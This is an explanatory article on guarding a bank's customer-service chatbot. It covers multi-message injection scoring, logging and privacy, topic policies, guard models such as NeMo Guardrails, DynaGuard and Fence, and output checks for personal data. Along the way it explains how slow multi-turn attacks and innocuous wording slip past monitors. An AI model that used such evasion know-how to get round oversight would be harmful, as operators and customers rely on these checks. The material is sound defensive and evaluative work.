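To catch a series of individually mild messages, the monitor has to combine their scores. Averaging them doesn't work, because an average can never exceed the highest score in it. Corll shows that 20 suspicious messages that score 0.5 each average 0.5, the same as a single one, even if later messages count for more. With an alarm threshold of 0.7, the attacker could keep sending such messages indefinitely without triggering the alarm.

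Corll proposes adding evidence up instead. Without two bonuses, for steadily rising scores and for near-identical retries, the formula is:

score = *p* + 0.45 × *m* + 0.15 × (*c* − 1)

Here *p* is the highest score of any single message, *m* is the share of the user's messages that match a suspicious pattern, and *c* is the number of different kinds of pattern matched so far. The score is 0 if nothing has matched and cannot exceed 1. Corll's default threshold is 0.7.

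Suppose the bank defines two patterns worth 0.3 each: questions about what staff may refund without a manager, and claims that somebody has already given approval. A customer sends six messages:

| Customer's message | Pattern | Message score | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was the £12 fee on Friday? | none | 0 | 0 |
| When is my next card payment due? | none | 0 | 0 |
| Can staff refund a fee without a manager? | staff limits | 0.3 | 0.45 |
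| Could they refund £60 without a manager? | staff limits | 0.3 | 0.53 |
| Could they refund £45 without a manager? | staff limits | 0.3 | 0.57 |
| A manager has already approved mine. | claimed approval | 0.3 | 0.75 |

After the last message, four of the six match and there are two kinds of pattern, so the score is 0.3 + 0.45 × 4/6 + 0.15 = 0.75. That crosses the threshold, although no single message scored above 0.3. The alarm doesn't prove bad intent, because a branch manager may really have approved her refund, and people do ask how refunds work when they want £12 back.

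A weakness of the formula is that *m* falls as harmless messages accumulate. If the same four messages appeared in a 16-message conversation, the score would be only 0.56. The bank could reduce the problem by calculating *m* over recent messages only.

Corll tested the full formula on 10,654 conversations and reports a recall of 90.8% with a false positive rate of 1.20%. The recall is probably higher than it would be on real attacks, because Corll assembled 579 of the 588 attack conversations from sentences sorted into the categories that the detector looks for. No public collection of real injection attacks over several messages existed. On two other collections, where attackers deliberately used innocuous language, recall was zero. Corll excluded these from the results as a different kind of problem, but fraudsters targeting a bank can also avoid suspicious phrases.

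Mishra and colleagues try to detect such attacks from the meaning of the messages. Their software measures how far a conversation has moved from its original topic, how much sensitive information the model has disclosed about each person or organisation, and whether the model is refusing less often. They report results as AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless conversation. A simple weighted sum of the three signals reached only about 0.60, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

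A small neural network that reads the signals in sequence did better. Trained on synthetic conversations, it scored 0.919 on a collection with attacks written by people. On the same collection, Qwen3Guard, a general guard model that reads the full transcript, scored 0.997, and Llama Guard 3, an older guard model, scored 0.695. The attacks and the harmless conversations came from different sources, so some of a model's score could have come from recognising the source. In a harder test, when the network was trained on four kinds of attack and tested on a fifth, its average AUROC fell to 0.647. These results suggest that the bank would do better to give a good guard model the whole transcript, when the delay is acceptable, than to engineer its own signals.

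The disclosure signal is still useful because it addresses many small requests for related data. The software keeps a list of attributes for each person or organisation, gives more weight to the confidential ones, and squares the share disclosed so far. One attribute out of five gives a factor of 0.04, and four out of five give 0.64, which reflects how quickly a nearly complete profile becomes identifying. The bank could keep a similar list for its fee rules, covering the limit, the exceptions, and who approves them. The method depends on recognising names correctly. In the team's own benchmark, the software could find more names in harmless conversations about Marie Curie and Alan Turing than in attacks on fictional people.

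A user can reset any session score by starting a new conversation. The bank's customers log in, so it can also keep totals for each account. Three refusals in one chat may mean only that a customer is confused, but three refusals in each of ten chats over a week are worth reviewing. A public chatbot such as Eurostar's can't keep account totals because its users don't log in.

Failed tool calls are also worth counting. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), David C expects most attackers to need several attempts to refine an attack. Responding to failed tool calls and failed API calls (requests from one program to another) could therefore expose an attack in its early stages. At the bank, one rejected lookup of somebody else's account number does no damage, but five in an hour suggest an attack.

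### What to record

David C, who is the NCSC's technical director for platforms research, advises operators to work out in advance how an attacker might corrupt their system and what normal use looks like. They should then log enough to recognise suspicious activity, potentially including the model's full input and output, its use of tools, and its API calls. For the bank, that could mean recording:

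- the complete input to the model, including retrieved passages, because the customer's words alone would not explain an answer that a hidden line in a letter caused
- each tool call with its details and result, including the calls that the software refused
- the draft answer as well as the version the customer received, so that staff can see what the output check removed
- each check's score and the version of the policy it applied, without which nobody can later tell whether the rule or the model was at fault
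- the action the system took, and any later correction by staff

The log must contain the input that the server sent to the model. If Eurostar had kept only the latest message from each exchange, an investigator would have found a series of polite questions. Logging also has little value if nobody receives an alert. None of the control panels for the eight plugins in *When AI Meets the Web* showed operators any sign of the injection attempts.

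### Responding to an alert

The mildest response is a warning, which is only a small inconvenience to an honest customer. Mishra and colleagues design their default thresholds to trigger warnings instead of blocks. Their system can also slow the conversation down, write an audit record, or move the user to a stricter policy. Under a stricter policy, the bank's chatbot might still explain fees but no longer discuss refunds.

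Blocking a single answer works well for a clear violation, such as a draft that includes another customer's address. The bank then has to decide how much to tell the user. *Output guardrails*, a design record for the British government's GOV.UK Chat, describes two possible error messages, one that names the failed guardrail and one that reports only that a guardrail failed. The more specific message helps an honest user rephrase, but it also helps an attacker learn the rules by trial and error. Mishra and colleagues propose giving users and reviewers a short explanation of which signals led to the intervention, without revealing the thresholds.

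Ending the session removes any false instructions that have built up in the conversation history. It does little to stop someone who immediately opens another session, so the bank may also need to restrict the account's access to the chatbot and its tools. The restriction should cover nothing else, because a customer whose odd phrasing set off a false alarm must still be able to pay her rent.

It would be best to refer the woman with the six messages to a staff member, who can check whether a manager approved the refund. She then gets her £12 if she is telling the truth, and learns nothing about the limit if she isn't. But staff can handle only a limited number of these cases, and even a low rate of false alarms can fill their queue.

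The bank should refuse first and investigate afterwards when a tool call could move money or send a card. A customer can repeat a refused request ten minutes later, but a card already posted to a fraudster is much harder to recover.

### The privacy cost

People explain a missed payment by mentioning a divorce, an illness or a lost job, so the bank's log can reveal more than the account itself. David C's advice covers detection but not how long to keep such records or who may read them.

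In Britain, the main constraint is the UK GDPR, the country's general data protection law. It requires an organisation to collect only the personal data it needs for its purpose, store the data securely, keep it no longer than necessary, and tell people how it is used. The law doesn't specify how long a chatbot log can be kept, so the bank has to choose a period and justify it.

A short retention period protects customers but can destroy evidence. Pen Test Partners' report on Eurostar went unanswered for nearly a month, and an operator that deletes transcripts after 30 days could lose the relevant ones before anybody reads such a report. A reasonable compromise is to delete ordinary transcripts after a few weeks, keep scores and rule names for longer, and keep full transcripts only of conversations under investigation.

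Redacting a conversation before storing it reduces the damage if the log leaks, but it can remove the pattern the bank is looking for. If the software replaces every account number with the same asterisks, five attempts on five accounts look like five attempts on one. Replacing each number with its own consistent code keeps the accounts distinguishable and still protects the numbers if the log leaks, provided the bank stores the key elsewhere.

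Staff access to transcripts needs limits too, since an employee might look up a neighbour or a former partner. Reviewers can work from redacted text and open the original only for a stated reason, which the system records. If the bank sends transcripts to an outside company's guard model, that company's staff and storage pose the same privacy risk.

The bank should tell customers before their first message that it records and checks the conversation, and that staff may read it. If it keeps account totals, it should disclose those too. The totals record how suspicious each customer has seemed, and some of that suspicion will be mistaken. The bank should let old scores expire, give customers a way to challenge a restriction, and keep the scores out of unrelated decisions, such as whether to grant a loan.

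## How is a chatbot kept to its domain?

The bank has to write a rule down before it can warn or restrict anyone for breaking it. Employees would apply a rule like "only banking support" differently. If a customer asks whether her card works in Turkey, one employee might call it a card question and another a travel question. A guardrail therefore needs a policy that settles such cases in advance.

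### Writing the policy

NVIDIA's *Prompt Templates*, guidance from the chip maker on its guardrail software, divides the instructions for a guard model into a role and a set of core rules. If the role is a banking assistant, questions outside banking are off-topic by default. The operator then lists any subjects within banking that it also wants to block, such as cryptocurrency or insurance claims. This saves the bank from having to list poems, puzzles and everything else a customer might ask for. The hard cases are then at the edge of banking, where the policy needs exceptions. The bank's policy could have six rules:

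| Rule | The chatbot may | The chatbot may not |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scope | Discuss the bank's accounts, cards, payments and loans | Discuss anything else, except to handle greetings, thanks and complaints |
| 2. Accounts | Discuss the logged-in customer's own account, and explain how to get authority over a relative's | Discuss the details of anybody else's account |
| 3. Investments | Describe the bank's savings and investment products | Recommend a product, or forecast prices or interest rates |
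| 4. Refunds | Explain a fee and how to ask for it back | Promise a refund or estimate the chance of getting one |
| 5. Internal limits | Quote published fees and limits | Reveal, confirm or hint at limits in the staff handbook |
| 6. Fraud and danger | Help with lost cards, suspected fraud and threats, even when the message strays outside banking | Write messages that claim to come from the bank |

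The policy also has to say which rule wins when two conflict. Rule 6 overrides rule 1, so the chatbot helps a woman whose former partner has threatened her, even if most of her message is about him. Examples close to the edge of a rule are more useful than obvious ones, because they show where the edge is:

| Customer's message | Decision |
|---|---|
| Can I buy Bitcoin with my debit card? | Answer. She is asking how her card works and doesn't want investment advice. |
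| Will rates fall before my fixed loan ends in March? | Answer in part. Explain what happens to the loan in March, but don't forecast rates. |
| Mum's in hospital. Has her gas bill gone out? | Don't look it up. Explain how to get authority to manage her account. |
| Write me the text you'd send about a blocked card, so I can spot a fake. | Don't write it. Explain how to recognise a real one. |

None of these customers should get a flat refusal, but an input check that can only label a message on-topic or off-topic has no label for "answer in part". The bank can let all four messages through and use an output check to catch any reply that contains a forecast or imitates the bank's texts. The input check should block only messages that have no acceptable answer, such as a request for a poem about trains.

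Two employees can test the wording by classifying the same messages separately. If they disagree, the bank should clarify the rule before blaming the software. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025), a study of guard models for custom policies, describes a similar problem with a language model's labels. Human reviewers agreed with 90% of the labels only after four rounds of removing ambiguous policies and revising the model's instructions.

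### Keyword and pattern rules

The simplest check converts each message to a standard form, such as all lower case, and compares it with a list of words or patterns. If a bank lists "invest", "shares" and "Bitcoin", any message that contains one of them gets a standard refusal. The check takes a tiny fraction of a second, and staff can see which word caused a block.

But the list blocks the question about buying Bitcoin with a debit card, as well as "My husband shares this account". It lets through "Where should I put £5,000 so it grows?", which asks for investment advice without using a listed word. The bank could add "grows", but that would block a shop owner who wants a loan because her business grows every summer.

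Hoover and colleagues wrote a test case in which a policy forbids a chatbot from bringing up tax haven topics such as shell companies. A customer wants seashells for his niece, and the chatbot suggests a business in the Cayman Islands that sells them. The conversation follows the policy, but it contains many of the words a compliance team would put on a list of banned words.

Word lists work better when a violation has a fixed form, such as the title of the staff handbook or, as the next section explains, an account number.

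### Similarity between embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents a piece of text. An embedding model produces the list, and it has learned to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. The bank writes several example messages for each forbidden topic and stores their embeddings. When a customer writes, the software computes the embedding of her message and compares it with the stored ones. The usual measure is cosine similarity:

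cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a*₁*b*₁ + *a*₂*b*₂ + … + *a*ₙ*b*ₙ) / (|*a*| × |*b*|)

Here *a* and *b* are the two embeddings, and |*a*| is the length of *a*, the square root of the sum of the squares of its numbers. The result is 1 when both embeddings point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. If the result exceeds a threshold, the software assigns the message to the forbidden topic.

This invented example uses embeddings with two numbers, though real ones usually have hundreds. The bank has stored "Which fund should I buy?" as an example of a request for investment advice.

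| Text | Embedding | Cosine with the stored example |
|---|---|---|
| Which fund should I buy? | (3, 4) | 1.00 |
| Where should I put £5,000 so it grows? | (4, 3) | 0.96 |
| Which funds can I buy? | (5, 12) | 0.97 |
| How do I close my account? | (12, −5) | 0.25 |

With a threshold of 0.9, the check catches the question about £5,000 that the word list missed. It also blocks "Which funds can I buy?", which the policy allows. Raising the threshold doesn't help, because the allowed question scores higher than the forbidden one. The numbers are made up, but embeddings do tend to capture the subject of a sentence better than a small change in what the customer wants, such as from "can" to "should".

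The bank could also store allowed examples and give each message the label of its nearest example. That would fix this case, but staff would need to add examples for every similar pair they found. Embeddings more reliably detect messages unrelated to banking, since those are far from all the stored examples.

### Trained classifiers

A trained classifier learns the boundary from a few hundred or a few thousand messages that staff have labelled as allowed or forbidden. During training, software repeatedly adjusts the model's internal numbers to bring its predictions closer to the labels. The finished classifier estimates the probability that a new message is forbidden, and the bank chooses the threshold at which to block. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a study from JPMorgan Chase, describes a classifier built by adding two small layers to an existing embedding model.

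A classifier can learn that "should I buy" matters more than "fund" if the labelled messages include enough of both kinds of question. But it learns from those examples, not from the rule itself, so if every forbidden example mentions a fund, it may learn to block the word. If the bank starts selling travel insurance, the classifier will keep blocking questions about it until staff label new messages and retrain it.

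### Guard models that read the policy

A guard model takes the written policy and the conversation as input and outputs whether the latest message breaks a rule. NVIDIA's *Topic Control* describes one such model, whose instructions end by requiring it to answer only "on-topic" or "off-topic" so that ordinary software can act on the result. NVIDIA made it by training a general 8-billion-parameter model from Meta on conversations written by another language model. Models with more parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, generally need more computing power.

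The bank can permit questions about travel insurance just by editing a line of the policy. The guard can also use earlier messages, which may help it interpret "And what about £45?". However, it requires more computation per message and may interpret a sentence differently from the person who wrote it. A customer can also try to manipulate the guard, since it is a language model that reads her text.

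In an example from NVIDIA's *llama 3.1 nemoguard 8b topic control*, a user asks a company's support chatbot to speculate on how a recession might affect the business. The model labels the question "off-topic", which is defensible because the policy limits the chatbot to published information. But if the bank's guard treated the question about interest rates the same way, the chatbot would not tell the customer what happens to her loan in March.

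Someone writing a policy can easily give a guard a rule it cannot apply. NVIDIA's sample policy for an input check, for example, requires the chatbot's responses to be professional and accurate, but the chatbot has not yet responded when that check runs. The bank should therefore divide its policy by stage, with the scope rule in the input check and the bans on forecasts and refund promises in the output check.

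### NeMo Guardrails

The methods so far decide whether to block a message. NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails, an open-source toolkit, can also control what the chatbot does next. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) described the original design, in which the toolkit sits between the user and the language model. The operator writes the toolkit's rules in Colang, a language that mixes ordinary English with code.

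Suppose a customer writes, "You took £12 off me on Friday, any chance of getting it back?" The toolkit first reduces this to a canonical form, a short phrase that states what the customer wants. The bank has written canonical forms such as "ask for fee refund" in advance, with sample messages for each. The toolkit uses embeddings to find the samples closest to the new message and puts them in a prompt as examples for the language model, which writes the canonical form by following their pattern. According to *Safeguarding Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of guardrail methods, the toolkit uses a small ready-made embedding model and a fast nearest-neighbour search.

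Next, the toolkit looks for a flow that begins with "ask for fee refund". A flow is a sequence of steps the bank has written in Colang. In this one, the chatbot explains how refunds work and then offers to pass the request to staff. The toolkit takes the next step from the flow and calls the language model again to write the message. The bank has set the topic of the reply, but the model still generates the wording. It could explain the refund process correctly and also promise the customer her money, so the bank would still need an output check.

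When no flow matches, the language model generates the next step, using the existing flows as a guide. Rebedea and colleagues give the example of a travel company that has written a flow for booking bus tickets, which the model can adapt for a customer who wants a flight. This makes the chatbot more flexible, but it is a risk for a bank. A model given a flow for reversing duplicate card payments could adapt it to fees, which only staff may refund. The bank has to write flows for the requests it wants to refuse, because the chatbot may still respond to topics that have no flow.

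Rebedea and colleagues tested the design on customer messages to banks, sorted into 77 intents such as reporting a lost card. The test used three messages per intent, 231 in all. When the toolkit could search all the sample messages, OpenAI's text-davinci-003 produced the correct canonical form for 77% of the test messages. Accuracy fell to 65% with three samples per intent and to 50% with one. Most of the work of building such a system may therefore be writing good samples. The model chose the correct next step for 83% of the messages, so the second stage evidently corrected some of the first stage's errors.

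A different OpenAI model, gpt-3.5-turbo, scored only 38% because it often worded the canonical form differently. When the toolkit accepted any form with a similarity of at least 0.6 to the correct one, accuracy rose to 73%. All these models are now old, and newer ones would probably do better. The test also contained only banking questions, so it measured how well the toolkit distinguished between them, not whether it could recognise an off-topic request such as one for a poem.

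The toolkit called the language model three times in sequence to produce the canonical form, the next step and the message. The whole process took about three times as long and cost about three times as much as an ordinary answer. Rebedea and colleagues advised against using the toolkit as the only protection, especially for safety rules.

The current software still supports this design but no longer depends on it. The newest version in NVIDIA's *Release Notes* is 0.24.1. According to NVIDIA's *Colang Guide*, Colang 1.0 is still the default, and version 2.0, a complete redesign, is in beta. NVIDIA's *Engine Feature Support* describes two engines for running the rules. LLMRails runs the conversation flows written in Colang, and IORails runs fast checks on inputs, outputs and tool calls. NVIDIA introduced IORails in version 0.21 as an option for running topic, content and jailbreak checks in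 parallel. According to NVIDIA's *Rail Engine Support*, it can now run most of the toolkit's built-in checks without Colang.

An operator that only wants to keep a chatbot on topic can use the Topic Control guard without canonical forms. Since version 0.18, the toolkit can also store a guard's answers and reuse them when it receives exactly the same input, which NVIDIA says reduces delay and cost. The saving will be small for a bank whose customers mostly describe their problems in their own words.

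Before version 0.24, the software sometimes treated a guard's answer as a pass when it could not interpret the answer. Its checking service could also return a pass when it had been unable to run the requested check. Version 0.24 reports these cases as errors. An operator using an older version should test what happens when a check fails, because the log may record a failed check as a harmless message.

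### DynaGuard, a guard trained on thousands of policies

General harm filters don't catch violations of rules like the bank's, so Hoover and colleagues at the University of Maryland and the American bank Capital One wanted a guard that could apply a policy it had not been trained on. They cite Air Canada, which had to honour a refund its chatbot had mistakenly offered.

The team started with about 500 handwritten rules and used language models to expand them to 5,000. Typical rules were "Do not give discounts" and an instruction to call the sales team if a customer's budget exceeded $90,000. Software combined the rules into 40,000 different policies. For each policy, a language model wrote a conversation between a customer and a company's chatbot. In some, the customer tried to trick the chatbot into breaking a rule, and in others the chatbot broke one without any pressure.

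Another language model labelled the conversations one rule at a time, because models judge a single rule more accurately than a long list. If the chatbot had broken any rule, the whole conversation counted as a violation. DynaGuard was then trained to judge the entire policy at once. Human reviewers checked 743 of the more difficult training examples and agreed with 92.6% of the labels.

DynaGuard is built on Qwen3, a general language model from Alibaba. The team trained it on 40,000 of these conversations and 40,000 examples from ordinary safety datasets, then used reinforcement learning on 11,000 examples. The model made several attempts at each example, and the training reinforced those that scored above average. DynaGuard can write out its reasoning before it decides or answer immediately.

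The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations that people planned by hand and language models helped to write. Its policies have a median of ten rules, none of which appear in the training data. In one conversation, a gym's chatbot must not reveal when members train. A user asks for morning appointments if a certain member has a session on 15 August, and for afternoon appointments otherwise. The chatbot offers morning appointments, which reveals that the member has a session that day. As with the questions that reveal the bank's £50 limit, the chatbot never states the forbidden fact directly.

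The table shows F1 scores as percentages. The last column is the average over six collections of ordinary safety tests.

| Guard | Custom policies (DynaBench) | Ordinary safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard, 8 billion parameters, with reasoning | 73.1 | 81.1 |
| The same model without reasoning | 72.5 | 79.6 |
| DynaGuard, 1.7 billion parameters | 65.2 | 79.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 | 76.9 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters, before training | 60.7 | 68.8 |
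| ShieldGemma | 38.2 | 54.0 |
| NemoGuard | 23.7 | 72.3 |
| WildGuard | 20.9 | 80.0 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 13.1 | 72.1 |

WildGuard did almost as well as DynaGuard on ordinary safety but very badly on custom policies. In a separate experiment with a smaller Qwen3 model, training only on safety examples raised its DynaBench score from 26.7 to 33.3, while training only on the custom policies raised it to 75.4. Operators therefore can't assume that a guard with good safety scores will enforce their business rules.

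The older guards are probably not as far behind as their scores suggest, because Hoover and colleagues had to fit each policy into formats designed for fixed lists of harms. For Llama Guard 3, they added the entire policy as one extra category after existing ones such as violent crime and hate. WildGuard's results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 18.6 points around an average of 20.9. GPT-4o-mini is a better comparison because it received the same instructions as DynaGuard, and it was only three points behind. It was a small, cheap model even when OpenAI released it in 2024, so the result doesn't support the paper's claim that DynaGuard is competitive with frontier reasoning models.

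DynaGuard's error rate depended heavily on the type of rule. It was 1.4% for industry-specific rules, but 60.7% for rules with several clauses and 73.4% for rules that required factual knowledge. It was 53.4% for rules that required counting, such as a rule to transfer a customer only after she has said "representative" four times. The average category has only about 34 test conversations, so these figures are rough. They still suggest that the bank should split complicated rules into short ones and leave counting to ordinary software.

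The team also ran a test less like the training data, using instructions from IFEval, a public benchmark of whether models follow requests about format and wording. A small language model wrote 541 responses, 232 of which broke their instructions. DynaGuard caught 157 of the 232, a recall of 68%, and wrongly flagged 43 of the other 309, a false positive rate of 14%. If it performed like this on 10,000 of the bank's draft answers, 100 of them violations, fewer than one in 20 of its alarms would be real. The bank's rules are more about meaning than format, so DynaGuard might do better on them, but the bank would have to measure that itself.

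DynaGuard can also explain which rule an answer broke, and the chatbot can use the explanation to revise the answer. In the IFEval test, this corrected 32 of the 157 responses that DynaGuard had rightly flagged, so the bank should check revised answers before sending them.

Hoover and colleagues say that their guard, DynaGuard, works in "a fraction of the time" that large reasoning models need, but they report no measurements of delay. Comparing DynaGuard's two modes is more useful to an operator. Leaving out the written reasoning lowers performance on custom policies by only 0.6 points, and the model produces only a short label instead of several sentences.

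### Fence, a guard trained for one chatbot

Lakara and colleagues took the opposite approach and trained a separate small model for each rule of each application. They tested this on two of JPMorgan Chase's own systems. They built a guard against prompt injection for a tool that searches financial reports, and a guard against off-topic messages for a chatbot that answers questions about managing a company's cash.

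An organisation usually has plenty of harmless messages in its logs but few violations, so the team used language models to write more. A generator receives real harmless messages and a description of the rule, and writes messages that break it. A discriminator receives one real message and one synthetic message, guesses which is synthetic, and explains why. An optimiser then rewrites the generator's instructions so that later messages lack the features that gave the synthetic one away. The cycle repeats until the optimiser finds little left to improve or reaches a set number of rounds.

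This matters because every violation in the training data is synthetic and every harmless message is real. A guard could score perfectly in training by learning to recognise machine-written text, then fail when a person asked something off-topic. The same correlation caused trouble during development. When the team let the optimiser rewrite the discriminator's instructions as well, the discriminator gradually switched from judging whether a message looked real to judging whether it was harmful, so they left its instructions unchanged.

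The off-topic guard was trained on 250 real and 250 synthetic messages, and the injection guard on 500 of each. Both were versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. The test messages were all real and labelled by people. The table gives accuracy and macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for violations and for harmless messages.

| Check | Off-topic: macro F1 | Off-topic: accuracy | Injection: macro F1 | Injection: accuracy |
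|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma trained with Fence | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.92 | 0.95 |
| Gemma trained on violations from a single pass | 0.45 | 0.73 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| Classifier on an embedding model | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.89 |
| GPT-5.2 with written instructions | 0.45 | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Gemma without training | 0.44 | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.80 |

The off-topic results are much weaker than they look. The test had 154 harmless and 46 off-topic messages, so a check that passed every message would have 77% accuracy, slightly better than Fence, and a macro F1 of about 0.44. Untrained Gemma has the same scores, so it probably passed all or nearly all the messages.

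By a rough estimate from the two off-topic scores, Fence caught about 22 of the 46 off-topic messages (about 48% recall) and wrongly flagged about 24 of the 154 harmless ones (a false positive rate of about 16%), while GPT-5.2 caught only about two of the 46. Fence was clearly better, but a bank that used it to refuse messages would turn away about one in six customers with a legitimate question and still miss about half the off-topic requests.

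The injection guard did far better. It had twice as much training data, and attempts to manipulate a model may resemble one another more than off-topic questions do. GPT-5.2 had the opposite fault on this task, wrongly flagging roughly a quarter of the harmless messages, judging by its scores.

A model that flags almost nothing under one set of instructions and far too much under another may have had poor instructions. Lakara and colleagues had another language model write the instructions so that careful wording wouldn't favour either side. But the optimiser repeatedly rewrote the instructions for Fence's generator, and an operator using GPT-5.2 would also revise the policy after seeing the errors. The experiment therefore shows that a small trained guard can beat a large model with unrevised instructions, which is an easier test than beating one with a well-tested policy.

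The comparison with violations from a single pass is fairer, because it used the same model and amount of data. Repeating the cycle raised macro F1 from 0.45 to 0.66 for off-topic messages and from 0.86 to 0.92 for injection. Realistic examples seem to matter a good deal, although the off-topic result is based on only 46 violations.

### A general guard or a small one for a single policy?

Neither study compared a guard like DynaGuard with one like Fence on the same policy, so the choice depends mostly on cost, speed and how often the rules change.

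A small guard should be faster and cheaper to run. The computation a language model needs for each word is roughly proportional to its number of parameters, so a model with 1 billion needs about an eighth as much as one with 8 billion. The small guard also doesn't have to read the policy with every message. Lakara and colleagues claim savings in cost and delay but report no figures for either. The advantage shrinks if the bank needs a separate guard for each of its six rules. It is also smaller when the alternative is the smallest DynaGuard, which has 1.7 billion parameters and scores about eight points lower than the largest on custom policies.

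Changing a rule is much easier with a general guard, which needs only an edited policy. A small guard must be retrained, though this takes little computing power, since Lakara and colleagues used a single inexpensive graphics processor. Finding real messages and having people label them is likely to take longer than the training.

Even a one-line edit needs testing. A sentence that allows questions about travel insurance could make the guard more likely to allow questions about holidays, or about investment products that include insurance. The bank should keep a fixed set of labelled messages, including its borderline examples, and run them all through the guard after every change.

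The bank could begin with a general guard and have staff label a sample of the messages it passes and blocks. If a rule stays the same for months and applies to heavy traffic, the bank can use those labels to train a small guard for it. The bank can run both guards on the same new messages and keep the small one only if it makes no more of the errors that matter than the general one. Both kinds can run on the bank's own computers, so customers' messages about debts and divorces need not go to an outside company.

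## How are answers checked before they reach a user or another program?

The checks an answer needs depend on who or what receives it. A customer may see information she has no right to know, and a browser or database may run part of the text as a command. A guard model can check whether an answer promises a refund, but ordinary software finds account numbers and scripts faster and more precisely.

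### Card numbers and other fixed formats

The simplest way to find personal data is to search for its format. Microsoft's *PII entities supported by Presidio* lists the formats of personally identifiable information (PII) that Presidio, the company's open-source detector, recognises. For payment cards, Presidio looks for 12 to 19 digits and then tests a checksum, a calculation that valid card numbers must pass.

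Card numbers use the Luhn checksum. The software starts at the right-hand end and doubles every second digit, beginning with the one next to the last. If doubling gives more than 9, it subtracts 9. It then adds everything up, and the number passes if the total is a multiple of 10. This is the calculation for the made-up number 4000 1234 5678 9017:

| Digits | After doubling | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 4 0 0 0 | 8 0 0 0 | 8 |
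| 1 2 3 4 | 2 2 6 4 | 14 |
| 5 6 7 8 | 1 6 5 8 | 20 |
| 9 0 1 7 | 9 0 2 7 | 18 |

The total is 60, so the number passes. Changing any single digit would make it fail, which is why websites use the test to catch typing errors. But swapping the 9 and the 0 in the last group gives 4000 1234 5678 0917, which also adds up to 60. About one in ten random numbers passes, so the filter would flag about a tenth of a shop's 16-digit order references as cards.

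Passing the test doesn't show whether a bank issued the card, whether it still works, or who owns it. A number that fails can still be harmful. If the model copies a real card number with one wrong digit, the detector ignores it even though the other 15 digits are correct. Microsoft's *Credit card number* describes a detector in the company's compliance software that also skips numbers reserved for testing.

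Bank account numbers can be harder to recognise. Presidio identifies American ones, which have 8 to 17 digits, only by their pattern and by nearby words such as "account". They have no checksum, so an eight-digit account number looks much like a complaint reference or a date written as 20261007. International account numbers (IBANs) do have a checksum.

Secrets such as passwords and access keys vary more in format. Many access keys begin with a fixed prefix that a pattern can match, but a password can be any word. The bank knows its own secrets, so it can search each answer for their exact values.

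### Names and partial details

Names have no fixed format. Named-entity recognition uses a trained model to label the words that refer to people, places or organisations. The model uses the surrounding words, so it can often distinguish "Reading" the town from "Reading" the activity.

OpenAI released a more recent model of this kind, Privacy Filter, on 22 April, according to Bloomberg Tax's *OpenAI Releases Privacy Filter Model to Redact Personal Data* (2026). It labels a whole text in one pass with eight categories, including people, addresses, account numbers and secrets. The model is small enough for the bank to run on its own computers. OpenAI reports an F1 score of 96% on a public test collection.

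The same model did much worse in a test reported in *REDACT* (Vats, Agrawal and colleagues, 2026). The team, from the software company ServiceNow, had a language model write records full of fictional personal details and ran five detectors on 1,000 of them. The last column gives recall for the most sensitive details, such as religion, illness, criminal offences and dates of birth.

| Detector | F1 | Recall, most sensitive details |
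|---|---|---|
| Presidio | 0.195 | 0.07 |
| GLiNER, a general entity model | 0.320 | 0.42 |
| OpenAI Privacy Filter | 0.512 | 0.57 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.597 | 0.74 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.636 | 0.77 |

The test used 51 types of personal detail in 25 languages, with only 40 records in each language. Privacy Filter has eight categories, so it was bound to do poorly on some types. A British bank that cares mostly about names, addresses and account numbers in English would probably see better results from every detector. The two large language models may also have had an advantage, because generated text tends to state a person's religion or illness plainly, as Vats and colleagues acknowledge.

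Missing partial details is a more worrying weakness for the bank, because the last four digits of a number and a town may be enough for a neighbour to recognise someone. Presidio found only 2% of partial mentions, such as "J. Smith" or the last four digits of a number, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84%.

The F1 scores in the table also count a detection as correct if it overlaps any part of the right text. When Vats and colleagues required exact boundaries, Privacy Filter's F1 fell from 0.512 to 0.171. Some of those mismatches may be harmless, such as an extra space, but a check that masks only half of an account number leaves the rest visible.

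*PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) tested eight detectors, one of them specialised for finance, on ten merged datasets and found that they also carry over poorly from one field to another. Further training can help. OpenAI says that training Privacy Filter on a small amount of new data raised its F1 from 54% to 96% on one specialised task. For use in finance, it also recommends human review and testing on the operator's own material. The bank should therefore test any detector on its own chatbot's answers before relying on it.

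### Whose account number is it?

Account numbers look the same whoever owns them, so even a perfect detector would have trouble blocking a neighbour's number while letting a customer see her own.

The privacy theory of *contextual integrity* explains the difficulty. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025) lists the five parts of an information exchange under this theory: the type of data, the person it concerns, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions on sharing it. A format detector identifies only the type. *Chain-of-Authorization* (2026), a paper on access control in language models, likewise requires decisions to be based on both the user's permissions and the knowledge needed to answer her question.

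A filter can check a possible account number by looking it up in a table of real customers' details. Microsoft's *Learn about exact data match based sensitive information types* describes software that does this for emails and documents. The organisation supplies the table as hashes, which are codes that a one-way calculation produces from the original values. When text matches the pattern of an account number, the software hashes it and looks for the same code in the table. It then looks for supporting evidence nearby, such as the customer's surname or date of birth. This reduces false alarms, because a number that merely resembles an account number has no match in the table. Microsoft gives the example of a bank that stops staff from sending customers' account numbers outside the organisation.

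The hashes need protection too. There are only 100 million possible eight-digit numbers, so anyone who stole the table could hash them all and see which ones match. To prevent this, the bank has to mix a secret value into each hash and store that value separately from the table.

Looking up an account number shows that it belongs to a customer, but the bank needs to know whether it belongs to the customer using the chatbot. Because that customer has logged in, the bank's software can fetch the list of account numbers they may see and pass it to the output check. The check flags any other number in the same format, without needing to find out whose it is.

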